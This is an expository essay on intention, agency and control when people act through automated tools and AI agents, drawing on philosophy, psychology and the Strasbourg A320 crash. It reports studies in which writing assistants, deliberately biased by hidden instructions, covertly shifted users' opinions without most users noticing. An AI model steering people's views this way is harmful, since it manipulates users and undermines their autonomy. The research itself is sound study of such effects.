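# Intention and control when people act through automated tools

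## What intentions are and what control means

People often act through machines that do part of the work themselves. A pilot sets an altitude and the autopilot holds it. Someone enters a dentist's appointment in a reminder app and forgets about it until the phone buzzes. An AI agent is software built on a language model that uses tools to carry out a task of several steps on a person's instruction. It takes over more of the work, such as searching, comparing, filling in forms and paying. In each case the person wants something, does little, and gets a result. Philosophers, psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction study how what the person wanted is connected to the result, and how much control the person had over it. They do not all mean the same things by "intention" and "control", so this section begins with those terms.

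For example, a traveller going to a conference next month tells an AI agent to "book a cheap hotel near the conference". A few minutes later, she receives a confirmation email.

### Intention, desire, prediction and goal

An intention is a commitment to do something or bring it about. Unlike desires, intentions have to be consistent with one another and with what the person believes, because people plan around them. In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1984) explains that he could rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that he had no time for both, but that he would be making a mistake if he intended both.

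That thought is the core of the planning account of intention, which Bratman (1987) developed at book length. The account begins with the question of why people form intentions ahead of time. In his 1992 paper *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives two reasons. People often lack time to think at the moment of action, and they need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves.

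His example there is a flight home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Once he intends to take it, he has settled whether to go and stops weighing the matter. But the plan is only partial, because he hasn't decided how to get to the airport, and it will fail if he doesn't decide in time. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out before comparing prices. He could still take a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he chooses between those by weighing speed and convenience against cost. His intention to fly thus raises the question of how to get to the airport, and his intention to see the friend rules out one of the answers.

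People also tend not to reconsider their intentions. Suppose Bratman has decided on the theatre over a piano concert and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can afford them. If he reconsidered, he might rightly choose the concert. But reconsidering takes time and effort, and it may upset other plans he has made around the theatre. If these drawbacks outweigh the gain, it is reasonable for him to go in, even though someone deciding from scratch would choose the concert. People mostly rely on habits of when to reconsider, rather than calculating this each time, and Bratman judges those habits by how well they serve the person over the long run.

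The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) lays out a dilemma that critics have pressed against this account. If the usefulness of stable plans gives a person a reason for each planned act, a foolish decision creates a reason to carry it out. If it does not, the account recommends a way of thinking that sometimes leads people to do what they lack sufficient reason to do. The dispute is still open, though Bratman has since argued that consistency in one's plans has value as a form of self-government, and that a person can restore coherence either by giving up a goal or by taking the means to it.

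A more radical opponent denies that intentions are a separate kind of mental state. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defends the view that an intention is a desire paired with a belief. Bratman's best case against this is a traveller who finds two hotels equally good and simply picks one. She neither wanted it more nor thought it better, yet from then on she looks up the bus from that hotel and ignores the other. "Commitment" is a fair name for what has changed. We can describe what commitments do precisely enough to build on, even without settling what they consist of. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, specified formally when an artificial agent may drop a goal, and used this to analyse the roles that Bratman gives to intentions.

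Predictions are easy to mistake for intentions because the same words can express both. A traveller who says "I'm going to stay near the venue" could be doing either. If a prediction fails, the belief was mistaken, but if someone fails to do what she intended, and had not misjudged the means, then on Elizabeth Anscombe's view the mistake lies in what she did. Intentions and predictions also rest on different kinds of reasons. The traveller intends to stay near the venue because the first session starts at eight, and she predicts that she will because she usually books in time.

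Some philosophers hold that intending to do something includes believing that one will succeed, and it does sound odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not". Donald Davidson's counterexample is a man trying to make ten carbon copies as he writes. He may be making all ten intentionally without knowing whether the tenth is coming through. Davidson's view fits delegated tasks better, because someone who asks software to book a room may doubt that it will succeed and still intend to get one.

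Goals are even more like intentions. A goal is an outcome that a person works towards, and Bratman thinks one can have a goal without intending to reach it. In *Two Faces of Intention* he imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, steering a missile towards a target in each. He can hit either target, but he knows that the machines will shut down if he is about to hit both. Each target is hard to hit, so it makes sense to try for both. But if he intended to hit each one, he would intend two things that he believes he can't both do, so Bratman concludes that he tries to hit each target without intending to. Hugh McCann replied that this adds states that look just like intentions, and that it would be simpler to allow occasional exceptions to the demand for consistency. Similarly, a traveller who joins the waiting lists of two full hotels wants only one room, and software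 that treated both entries as firm intentions might well pay for two.

### Three levels of intention

An intention can concern a flight days away, as in Bratman's example, or a keypress that takes a fraction of a second. *The phenomenology of action* (Pacherie, 2008) connects these timescales by distinguishing three levels of intention.

A distal intention is a plan to act later. It describes the action but leaves many details open, because they depend on circumstances that nobody can yet foresee. A proximal intention is the decision to act here and now. It applies the plan to what the person can see, such as a particular cup, page or button. A motor intention guides the movement in detail. For example, a person reaching for a cup grips it differently if she means to drink than if she means to turn it upside down, and she doesn't need to think about her fingers in either case.

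Each level has its own form of control. At the distal level, Pacherie calls it rational control. The person makes sure that one step has succeeded before starting the next, revises the plan when something blocks it, and watches for unacceptable side effects. At the proximal level, she does much the same for the immediate goal and situation, at the speed of conscious perception. Motor control is faster and partly independent. Pacherie cites an experiment by Pisella, Arzi and Rossetti in which people pointed at a green target that sometimes jumped, changed colour, or did both just as the hand set off. They were told to follow a jump but to stop if the colour changed. When the target did both, people making movements within a window of about 200 to 290 milliseconds followed it to its new place anyway, because their hands corrected course before they could act on their decision to stop.

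A distal intention causes a proximal one, which causes a motor one, and the higher levels remain active while the lower ones operate. Not every act needs all three. People do many things on the spur of the moment, and routine actions may start without any conscious decision, with a proximal intention forming only when the person notices what she is doing and carries on.

One objection is that motor intentions are not really intentions, because people are barely aware of them and could not put them into words. Pacherie grants both points but answers that motor intentions still represent a goal and the means to it, and that they bring about what they represent. *Motor Intentions*, a critique of an earlier version of the model, finds that some of them violate constraints that any intention should meet, and proposes a narrower set that satisfies them. Whether motor intentions count as intentions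 matters little for action through machines. It matters more that filling in the details of a plan is work, that this work happens at several levels, and that a person can hand over more or less of it.

### What the traveller meant and what she said

The traveller's distal intention is to have somewhere to sleep on the nights of the conference, within walking distance of the venue, at a price her employer will reimburse. Her seven-word request does not specify the nights, the price, or whether "near" means ten minutes on foot or twenty by tram. It also leaves open whether she needs free cancellation, and whether "book" means pay now or show her some options first. If her calendar lists two conferences, the city is unclear too.

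She had already decided some things that she didn't state, such as the walking distance. She had never settled others. She has no figure in mind for "cheap", and if a friend asked her whether a shorter walk was worth another forty euros a night, she would have to think. She doesn't care which floor she sleeps on. An instruction is underspecified when it leaves open choices that the person cares about. Better wording fixes this only up to a point because, as Bratman's idea of partial plans explains, plans for later are supposed to leave some details undecided. No interpreter, however skilled, can recover from her sentence a price limit that she never set.

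When the traveller books without the agent, she sees a particular hotel at a particular price, decides, and clicks, so all three levels of intention lie behind the purchase. The entry on the sense of agency in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses a click on a travel website as its example of a simple movement that serves a distant goal. When she uses the agent, her proximal intention is only to send a message, and her motor intentions guide only her typing. No human decides to pay for this room at this price unless the agent stops to ask her. Pacherie observes that every distal intention involves some faith, since people must trust themselves to adjust the plan when the time comes. Here the traveller trusts software to make those adjustments.

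### Actual control, perceived control and the sense of agency

The terms for control are, if anything, less consistent than those for intention. In *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, Skinner (1996) analysed more than 100 of them and sorted them partly by whether they concern objective control, subjective control or experiences of control. Four notions of control are enough here.

Actual control is how much what a person does, or could do, changes what happens. A person can have a choice without having control. *Isolating the Effects of Control, Choice, and Prediction* (Langlois, Cramer and Mohagen, 2002) separated the two in an experiment where participants expected to work on a task for a short or a long time, depending on which envelope they or the experimenter picked. Sometimes the envelopes held different times and sometimes identical ones, and a person who picks between identical envelopes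 has a choice but no control. *Perceived Control in Multiple Option Scenarios* (Cramer, Nickels and DeBlock, 2023) extended the idea to scenarios with two to five options, and compared the difference a choice makes with the control people think they have. If an agent showed the traveller three listings for the same room at the same rate, choosing among them would give her no control. But if she can cancel until midnight, she has some control over the booking even if she never uses that option.

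Perceived control is a person's belief about how much actual control she has. The encyclopedia entry *Control, Perceived* divides it into contingency, the belief that the outcome can be controlled, and competence, the belief that one is able to control it. The traveller may think that careful instructions produce better bookings but doubt that she can write them, and she may be wrong about either.

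The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, divide it into a feeling and a judgement. The feeling of agency is an immediate, unreflective sense of "that was me" that requires no concepts. Researchers usually measure it indirectly, for instance through temporal binding, the tendency to perceive an action and its outcome as closer in time than they were. The judgement of agency is what a person says on reflection about whether she caused or controlled an outcome. It draws on the feeling and on background knowledge, such as the fact that nobody else was in the room. Perceived control, by contrast, can exist before anything has happened, as a belief about what one would be able to change.

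People can feel agency over movements they do not make. In the "helping hands" experiment by Wegner and colleagues, which Synofzik and colleagues describe, participants kept their arms still while another person's hands appeared where their own would normally be and made a series of gestures. When participants heard an instruction for each movement beforehand, they reported a high degree of agency over the other person's hands.

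The reverse happens after certain injuries to the frontal lobes. Patients with anarchic hand syndrome reach for objects near them but experience the movement as involuntary, as something they did not produce. The patient's own brain and body produce the movement, but a patient who cannot stop her hand may not control it in any useful sense. Healthy people provide a clearer case, at least for judgements about who produced a movement. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) reports a study by Farrer and colleagues in which participants moved a cursor with a joystick. When the cursor's path deviated from their movement by more than 50 degrees, they attributed their own movements to someone else.

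All four notions can diverge in a single hotel booking. If the agent always books the same chain, whatever adjectives the instruction contains, the traveller's word "cheap" changes nothing, so she has no actual control over the price through her wording. She may still believe that her wording made the difference, feel nothing in particular when the email arrives, and later tell a colleague that she found a bargain.

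### The steps from plan to result

An intention that someone carries out through a machine passes through five steps, and it can go astray at any of them.

1. The traveller forms the intention. The tools she uses may already influence this, for example through the hotels that an app happens to show her first.
2. She expresses it in words or button presses, and leaves some of it out.
3. The system interprets what she expressed. It has to turn "near" into a distance and "cheap" into a price, or else ask her.
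4. She or the system keeps the intention while the work goes on, and revises it if the conference moves or the hotel sells out.
5. She recognises the intention in the result, or fails to. She opens the confirmation and decides whether this is the room she meant, and whether she was the one who booked it.

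## How intentions are formed, and how tools shape them

The traveller decided to stay near the conference before she typed anything to the agent. Psychologists studied how people make such decisions long before software could take part in them. Their findings help us judge what changes when a tool is involved before a person has decided.

### Before and after the decision

In the 1980s Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer divided action into four phases: deliberating, planning, acting and evaluating. The decision comes between the first two. They called this decision crossing the Rubicon, after the river Julius Caesar crossed to start a war he could not call off.

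In *Changing Behavior Using the Model of Action Phases*, Keller, Gollwitzer and Sheeran describe what a person has to do in each phase. While deliberating, the traveller weighs whether the conference is worth a week of her time and whether she can get the money for it. Once she has decided to go, she plans when, where and how to do what the trip requires. Then she acts, and keeps at it when the registration site crashes. Afterwards she judges whether the trip gave her what she wanted.

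The main claim of the action-phase model is that deciding on a goal changes how people think. Someone who is still deliberating does best to take in all the information and weigh it impartially. After the decision, doubts about whether the goal was a good idea get in the way, so people play them down and focus on carrying it out. Bratman argued that a person is often right not to reopen a settled question. According to the action-phase model, she will also look at the evidence differently once she has decided.

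To test this, researchers get people to deliberate or plan, then give them an unrelated task. Some participants spend about fifteen minutes on a personal question they haven't settled, such as whether to move to a quieter part of town, and list the good and bad consequences of each choice. Others write down the steps for a project they have already decided on. In one study the task was a game in which each pump makes a balloon more valuable but may burst it, and people who had been deliberating stopped pumping sooner. In another, people who had been planning were more confident of their answers to general-knowledge questions. Winterich and Nenkov found that deliberating made people save more, but only if they also learned that others saved a lot.

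These experiments compare people who are still making a decision with people who are planning how to carry one out. They don't follow one person through a single decision, and the difference between the groups could come from either one. In real life, people can also deliberate and plan at the same time. In March the traveller decides to go to the conference, but she doesn't choose a hotel until May, so she is planning the trip while still deliberating about the room. If the savings result holds more widely, a list of hotels will affect her more while she is still choosing than after she has chosen.

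### Does a conscious decision start the movement?

The action-phase model assumes that deciding affects what people do. An experiment that Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published in 1983 led many people to doubt this.

Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The participants also reported the time on a clock when they first felt the will to move. Researchers already knew that a slow negative shift in voltage, the readiness potential, precedes movements that people start themselves. In Libet's recordings, it began about 350 milliseconds before the reported intention, according to *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, a paper that defends a form of free will. Libet concluded that the brain starts such actions unconsciously, though he thought people could still veto them at the last moment.

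Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2012, which *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) sets out and extends. To obtain a readiness potential, researchers take the stretch of recording before each movement, line the stretches up at the moment of movement, and average them. This leaves out the times when the voltage drifted the same way but no movement followed. Such drifts are common, because brain activity at one moment resembles activity a moment earlier. Similarly, a hydrologist who averaged a river's level over the hours before every flood would find a steady rise, but the river also rises many times without flooding, so the start of a rise doesn't mean that a flood is coming.

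Schurger's model adds up a weak constant push and random noise, while some of the total leaks away:

change in x = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here x is the accumulated activity, I is the push, k is the leakage rate, c is the size of the noise, and ξ is a new random number for each time step Δt. The person moves shortly after x reaches a threshold. If she has no reason to move now rather than two seconds from now, the noise largely determines when x gets there. The decision is complete only at the threshold, so the early part of the readiness potential is not a decision she has yet to notice.

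The model implies that the signal should disappear when people have reasons for their choice, because those reasons drive the decision rather than the noise. Maoz and colleagues tested this with 18 people, who saw the names of two charities and pressed a key to choose one. In some blocks of trials, the choice determined which charity would get $1,000. In others, each charity would get $500 whichever key they pressed. The screens and movements were the same, but people took 2.3 seconds on average over the choices that mattered and about 1 second over the others. Their choices matched their earlier ratings of the charities 91 per cent of the time when the money depended on them, compared with 52 per cent when it did not.

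A clear readiness potential preceded the arbitrary choices but not the deliberate ones. The first statistical test of its absence was inconclusive, but the evidence for absence became moderately strong when Maoz and colleagues measured the voltage against a baseline just before the movement. Of the 18 participants, 14 showed a significant downward slope before arbitrary choices, and 5 still did before deliberate ones. Slower decisions might have blurred the signal, but it was still missing when the researchers compared the fastest deliberators with the slowest of those choosing arbitrarily. A later signal, which reflects preparation to move one hand, was the same in both conditions. So people prepared the movement either way, and the readiness potential cannot be a simple marker of preparation.

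Libet's result is therefore weak evidence that conscious intentions never cause actions, and it has little bearing on decisions that matter to people. It doesn't follow that conscious intentions do cause actions. In the study by Maoz and colleagues, participants pressed a key as soon as they had decided, with no clock to record when they became aware of their decision, and an unconscious process elsewhere in the brain could have determined which charity they preferred. In their model, an unspecified "Region X" determines this preference, and the model would fit equally well whether or not that region's activity was conscious.

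Libet's task also concerned only the proximal intention, the decision to move now. His participants had agreed to flex their wrists long before any readiness potential began, and that agreement explains why they moved at all. Better evidence that such earlier intentions matter comes from experiments in which some people with a goal also plan when, where and how they will act on it. Keller and colleagues report that these plans, called implementation intentions, help people reach their goals. But this finding doesn't separate the effect of having a plan from the effect of being conscious of it.

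The clock reports have their own weakness. In 2009 William Banks and Eve Isham played a tone after each button press and varied the delay. The time at which people said they had formed the intention shifted with the tone, so they must have worked out at least part of their answer after the press.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

People can also be wrong about what they chose. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed participants the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

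Participants detected no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they preferred the face in front of them, sometimes by naming a feature that only this face had, such as earrings. Johansson and colleagues found no clear difference in emotion, specificity or certainty between these explanations and the ones people gave for their real choices. Detection was no better when the two faces looked less alike, but it improved when people could look for as long as they liked. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

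A fluent, confident explanation is therefore poor evidence that the person had the intention she describes, because she may be looking at the result and working out what would have made her choose it. But the experiment doesn't show that people lack intentions, since the participants did prefer one face when they pointed at it. Their preferences between strangers' faces were also probably slight. Someone who asked an agent for a hotel in Lisbon would surely notice a booking in Porto, but she could more easily miss that the agent had picked the second of two similar hotels she had looked at. What she said she wanted before the agent acted is better evidence of her intention than the reasons she gives afterwards for liking the room.

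### Suggestions that arrive before the writer has decided

Johansson's participants made a choice before the experimenter changed it, but writing assistants that complete sentences can put an opinion on the screen before the writer has settled on one. These suggestions can affect both the writer's opinion and their intentions, such as a decision about what to argue in a post.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, which suggested a continuation about a second and a half after they stopped typing. For half of these people, hidden instructions made the assistant favour the view that social media is good, and for the other half, the view that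 it is bad. Writers could accept the suggestion word by word, ask for another or ignore it.

Separate judges rated the posts sentence by sentence and found that people with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for its side. Participants then gave their own opinions in a survey. In the control group, 35 per cent said social media was good for society, compared with 45 per cent of those whose assistant had favoured that view. Each assistant shifted opinions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect.

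Haste played a part, since participants were working for pay and might have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. On a scale from −1 to 1, the posts of people who wrote for less than 160 seconds differed from the control group's by 0.38 on average. But the difference was still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes, and participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

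Few participants noticed the assistant's influence. When it favoured the side they already agreed with, 10 per cent found its suggestions unbalanced. When it favoured the other side, 30 per cent found them unbalanced, but only about 20 per cent thought it had inspired or changed their argument. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for opinions before the task, because stating a view might have committed people to it. They can still attribute the difference between the groups to the assistants, because participants were randomly assigned, but they can't say how far any one person's opinion moved.

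To study how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026, *Reactive Writers*) interviewed 19 people who had just written with a similar assistant, replaying each session to ask about particular moments. Suggestions tended to appear when writers paused to think, and the writers then stopped looking for their own ideas and judged the one on the screen. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one of them said. Many accepted a sentence because they agreed with it or it didn't contradict them, even if they would never have thought of it. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

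These writers nevertheless felt in control, since they could reject any suggestion or edit it later. They did control each sentence, but they had less control over which topics came up for them to judge, and people can agree with many points they would not have chosen to make themselves.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even in the text they composed themselves. Some of this match would occur even if the suggestions had no influence, because the assistant continued whatever the writer had already typed. Someone who had started writing about mental health would see more suggestions about it.

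Newer experiments address some of these gaps, including two that Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should be allowed to vote, as Science News reported in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 2,582 people took part. The researchers had recorded the opinions of the 1,097 people in the second experiment weeks beforehand, so they could measure any change. Attitudes moved towards the side the assistant's suggestions favoured.

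Scientific American reports that this included people who used none of the suggested text. That counts against one explanation Jakesch and colleagues considered, that people accept a suggested sentence and later infer their opinion from having written it. Reading and judging a suggestion may be enough to change someone's opinion, though people who reject the wording can still make the same point in their own words.

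Warnings did not protect people in the Williams-Ceci experiments, and about three-quarters of participants called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, had more success with warnings in a medical setting. They told people how often an AI system's recommendations were wrong. Stressing its risk of error, rather than its accuracy, made people less likely to follow incorrect advice and to take on its bias. People told to expect errors can look for medical recommendations that are plainly wrong, but a one-sided list of true points about social media contains no errors to find.

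These effects may differ in size with the assistants people use today. Jakesch and Bhat both used models based on GPT-3, which write much worse than current ones, and both deliberately made the bias strong. Suggestions from current assistants could be more persuasive because they are better written, or less persuasive if their bias is weaker.

### Decision-level agency

The writers in these studies typed or accepted every word and could see the words appear. Researchers who study the sense of agency mostly ask about control of this kind, over movements and their effects. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, argues that this work leaves out the decision itself. Kong proposes a further level, decision-level agency, the experience of originating a decision or intention and committing to it. A person can have this experience without moving, for example when she resolves not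 to reply to a message.

Kong argues that deciding is a mental action and so can come with its own sense of agency. An experiment Kong cites gives this some support. Participants reported about as much agency over a tone when they believed their thought had triggered it as when they believed their movement had. The proposal matters for AI because a system can influence which options a person considers and how she compares them, including in conversation while she is still forming her goal. She may then freely press a button, and know that she pressed it, even though the idea came largely from the system.

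Kong's article is a conceptual analysis and reports no new experiment. It lists five predictions for others to test. One is that AI suggestions will lower people's ratings of decision-level agency while leaving measures of control over outcomes unchanged. Kong suggests having people make silent choices, some on their own and some after a strong recommendation from an AI system, and comparing how much each choice felt like their own.

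The writing studies give reason to doubt that prediction, at least for suggestions whose influence people don't notice. Bhat's interviewees felt in control of their texts even while taking topics from the assistant, and most of Jakesch's participants didn't think the assistant had changed their argument. Nobody asked either group Kong's exact question, but people who don't notice an influence have little reason to rate a decision as less their own. Kong uses "autonomy" for both the experience of having decided and the capacity to form one's own intentions, and a suggestion could reduce the capacity without changing the experience. To detect that, an experimenter would need to know what people would have decided without the suggestion, either from a control group or from views recorded weeks earlier, as in the Williams-Ceci study.

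## How people express intentions to machines

A person who knows exactly what she wants must still communicate it to the machine, then find out whether the machine did what she meant. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman analysed both tasks in the 1980s, when people mostly instructed machines with commands, knobs and buttons. His account still explains a good deal about what goes wrong, including when people give instructions in ordinary language.

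### Norman's stages and the two gulfs

Norman divided the use of a machine into seven stages, listed in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023). The person sets a goal, forms an intention, works out a sequence of actions and carries it out. Then she perceives what the machine has done, interprets it and compares it with her goal, trying again if the result falls short.

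Suppose the traveller books her room on an ordinary hotel website. Her goal is to have somewhere to sleep during the conference, and she forms the intention to find a room on this site. She works out that she has to enter a city and dates before she can sort by price, and does so. She sees a new page, takes it to be a list of rooms free on her dates, and checks whether any would suit her. Norman's "goal" is close to Pacherie's distal intention, while his "intention" is narrower, a decision about what to do with this particular machine.

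In the gulf of execution, a person knows what she wants but not how to get the machine to do it. In the gulf of evaluation, she can't tell from the machine's response whether it has done it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that both gulfs occur with objects as simple as door handles. On the hotel website, the traveller is in the gulf of execution if she can't find how to add a second night, and in the gulf of evaluation if she presses "Pay" and the site returns her to its home page without a message.

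Both gulfs reduce actual control. A website may allow free changes until midnight, but this is of little use to someone who can't find the button or doesn't realise she has booked the wrong night.

### Slips, mistakes and mode errors

Norman also distinguished two kinds of error, slips and mistakes. In a slip, the person has the right intention but does something else. In a mistake, she does what she intended, but the intention was wrong. If the traveller means to arrive on 12 May but clicks on 13 May, she has made a slip. If she clicks on 13 May because she has misremembered when the conference starts, she has made a mistake.

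The difference matters because the same safeguard won't catch both. A page that displays "Arriving 13 May?" may well alert her to the slip, because she had a different date in mind, but it won't alert her to the mistake, because she meant to enter that date.

Some machines respond to the same input in different ways depending on a setting, or mode. A person makes a mode error when she acts as though the machine were in a different mode from the one it is in, as when someone types a password with Caps Lock on. Norman counted mode errors as slips, because the intention is right and the action would have been right in the other mode.

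### The Strasbourg crash

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flying from Lyon hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died. According to the French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the aircraft started its final descent at the right distance from the airport but descended at 3,300 feet per minute instead of the required rate of about 800.

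The pilots could set the autopilot's descent either as a vertical speed in feet per minute or as a flight-path angle in degrees. A button switched between the two modes, but both used the same knob and display window. The captain had correctly worked out that the approach required an angle of 3.3 degrees. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *Airbus A320-111*, the window would have shown this angle as "-3.3", while a descent of 3,300 feet per minute would have appeared as "-33", without the last two zeros. The autopilot was almost certainly in vertical-speed mode.

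The investigators never established with certainty how the crew came to command such a steep descent. They rated two explanations "quite probable". In the first, the captain set 3.3 believing that the autopilot was in angle mode. He may have forgotten to change the mode, or pressed an identical button nearby that switched the altitude display between feet and metres. In the second, he knew he was in vertical-speed mode but set "33" mechanically, because that was the number he remembered from his briefing. They couldn't rule out a malfunction of the control panel, but thought it very improbable.

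The captain made a slip in both explanations, since he meant to fly the normal descent, but only the first involves a mode error. The first explanation is harder to classify if he was confused about which vertical mode went with the heading mode he was using, because acting on a false belief about how the machine works is closer to a mistake than a slip.

The layout of the panel made the error easier to make. The mode button was in the middle and the knob was some way to the right, so an interruption could easily come between the two steps. A pilot in a hurry could also start the descent with the knob alone, by turning it and pulling it out. This crew was in a hurry because they had switched to this approach late and were still trying to line up with the runway when the controller cleared them to descend. Both pilots were also new to the aircraft, with 162 and 61 hours on the type.

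They then had about a minute to notice. The main display in front of each pilot showed the selected heading, speed and altitude, but not the selected vertical speed or angle. It also showed the active mode, with a box around it for ten seconds after a change, but a pilot looking at the navigation display could miss this. The needle for actual vertical speed stopped at 2,000 feet per minute, so the pilots had to read two amber digits to find out how much faster they were descending.

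Both pilots were concentrating on their course and had left out many of the spoken checks that might have exposed the descent. Twenty-eight seconds before the impact, the captain saw that the aircraft was going too fast and extended the airbrakes, apparently without asking why. The investigators thought he very probably trusted the autopilot to do "what he thought it had been asked to do". The aircraft had no system to warn of approaching ground.

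The investigators found at least two earlier incidents, in different countries, that closely resembled the mode confusion they suspected, and at least one airline had forbidden its pilots to use the angle mode. This can't all be put down to one careless crew. After the accident, new displays added the two missing zeros, so that a pilot who set 3,300 feet per minute would see "-3300". That makes the slip much easier to spot for anyone who looks at the window.

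### When language is the interface

The autopilot applied the active mode's unit to the captain's number, regardless of the approach he was flying. A human co-pilot who heard "three point three" just before landing would have known that it was an angle. Giving machines instructions in ordinary language is appealing for this reason, since a person can say what she wants and let the software operate the controls.

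Subramonyam and colleagues agree that language models narrow the gulf of execution, but they argue that the models create a new difficulty one stage earlier. Interface designers have mostly taken the user's intention as given. When someone clicks on "Bold", it doesn't matter to the designer how she decided to make the word bold. With a language model, forming the intention and putting it into words is almost everything the user does. Subramonyam and colleagues call the distance between a person's first intention and a prompt that would get a good result the gulf of envisioning, and they divide it into three gaps:

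- The capability gap: she doesn't know what the task should be, given what the model can do.
- The instruction gap: she doesn't know how to tell the model to do it.
- The intentionality gap: she doesn't know what to expect from the model's output.

For example, a model given the prompt "Write a toast for Taylor" will probably produce a bland toast. A better prompt would say that Taylor is the user's best friend, that the occasion is a retirement party, and that the toast should last five minutes, include some humour and wish Taylor well on the golf course. To write that prompt, the user has to know that a model can follow instructions about length and tone, and to have thought about what kind of toast she wants to give.

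A conventional interface prompts people to specify details they might otherwise leave out. A hotel website won't search until a traveller has entered her dates, and its price slider shows her that she could set a limit. An empty chat box accepts "book a cheap hotel near the conference" without prompting her to decide anything else.

People also find it harder to predict what a language model will do. Subramonyam and colleagues describe a writer who imagines a long heading on the page, sees that it would look clumsy, and shortens it before typing it. She can do this because she knows how her word processor behaves. Few people understand a language model's behavior that clearly, and the same prompt can produce different results, so they have to try something and see what comes back. Trial and error is reasonable for writing a toast, but it can waste money when the task is booking a non-refundable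 room.

The gulf of envisioning is a theoretical proposal, but studies of prompting fit it fairly well. An early study, *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2023), looked at people without expertise in prompting. According to *Conversations in Space* (Amin, Adatepe and colleagues, 2026), the study found that these people wrote prompts opportunistically, struggled to say precisely what they wanted, and had no systematic way to judge the model's output.

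Practice doesn't remove every difficulty. Amin and colleagues interviewed eight people who used language models intensively at work: three designers or researchers of user interfaces and five software developers. Six were frustrated that they couldn't easily change one part of a result without the model changing the rest. One was afraid to ask for changes to something 90 per cent right, because a new request "might ruin what is already working". Eight interviews are too few to establish how common such fears are, but they show why a vague first prompt may have lasting effects, even when the user can follow it with a better one.

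### How much people leave unsaid

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied requests to deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. They collected two weeks of conversations from three junior researchers and found 203 cases where someone reworded a question after seeing the answer. In 176 of these, the final version contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45 per cent lacked a limit on the question, such as a period or a place, 37 per cent lacked a precise technical term, and 33 per cent lacked a preference about the answer, such as what to compare.

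These figures don't measure how often people leave things out in general. They cover only three researchers, and Wen and colleagues selected conversations in which the first question had not been enough. The researchers may also not have had some of the "missing" information when they asked. A person may learn the right term from the first answer, or realise only after reading it that she cares about one country rather than all of them.

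People can leave out details even when they have them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports a study in which researchers hired annotators to convey complete instructions through a chat interface. The annotators passed on everything only 34 per cent of the time. They didn't have to work out what they wanted, so unsettled intentions can't explain the omissions. But they had no personal stake in the result, and people might take more care with their own requests.

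To test how missing details affect answers, Wen and colleagues took detailed questions from three existing test sets and removed or blurred some of the information. In one question about the risk of a brain haemorrhage, they replaced "NSAIDs", a class of drugs, with "pain relievers". They gave both versions to three agents and judged every answer against the original question. Leaving out even one important detail made the answers significantly worse at meeting the original need, but the citations supported the agents' claims about as well as they did with the full questions.

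A user who checks the report's sources will find that they are sound, even though the report answers a somewhat different question from the one she had in mind. The agents' searches suggest how this happens. When they had less detail, the agents searched more widely, took fewer search terms from the user's question, and relied more on what they had learned in training.

Asking again may not reveal the problem either. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), language models wrote ten programs from each incomplete description of a simple coding task. These programs varied more on average than programs written from complete descriptions. Yet for 50 to 73 per cent of the incomplete descriptions, depending on the model and the test set, all ten programs behaved the same way. A user who saw these results would have little reason to suspect that her description allowed programs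 that behave differently.

### Why leaving things out is often sensible

Spelling out everything would be a bad response to these findings. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, cooperative speakers give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. People need to say less when they share more background. The traveller doesn't tell a colleague that her hotel room should have a bed, or that the hotel should be open in May. Both know what hotels are for, and the colleague may also know what their employer will pay.

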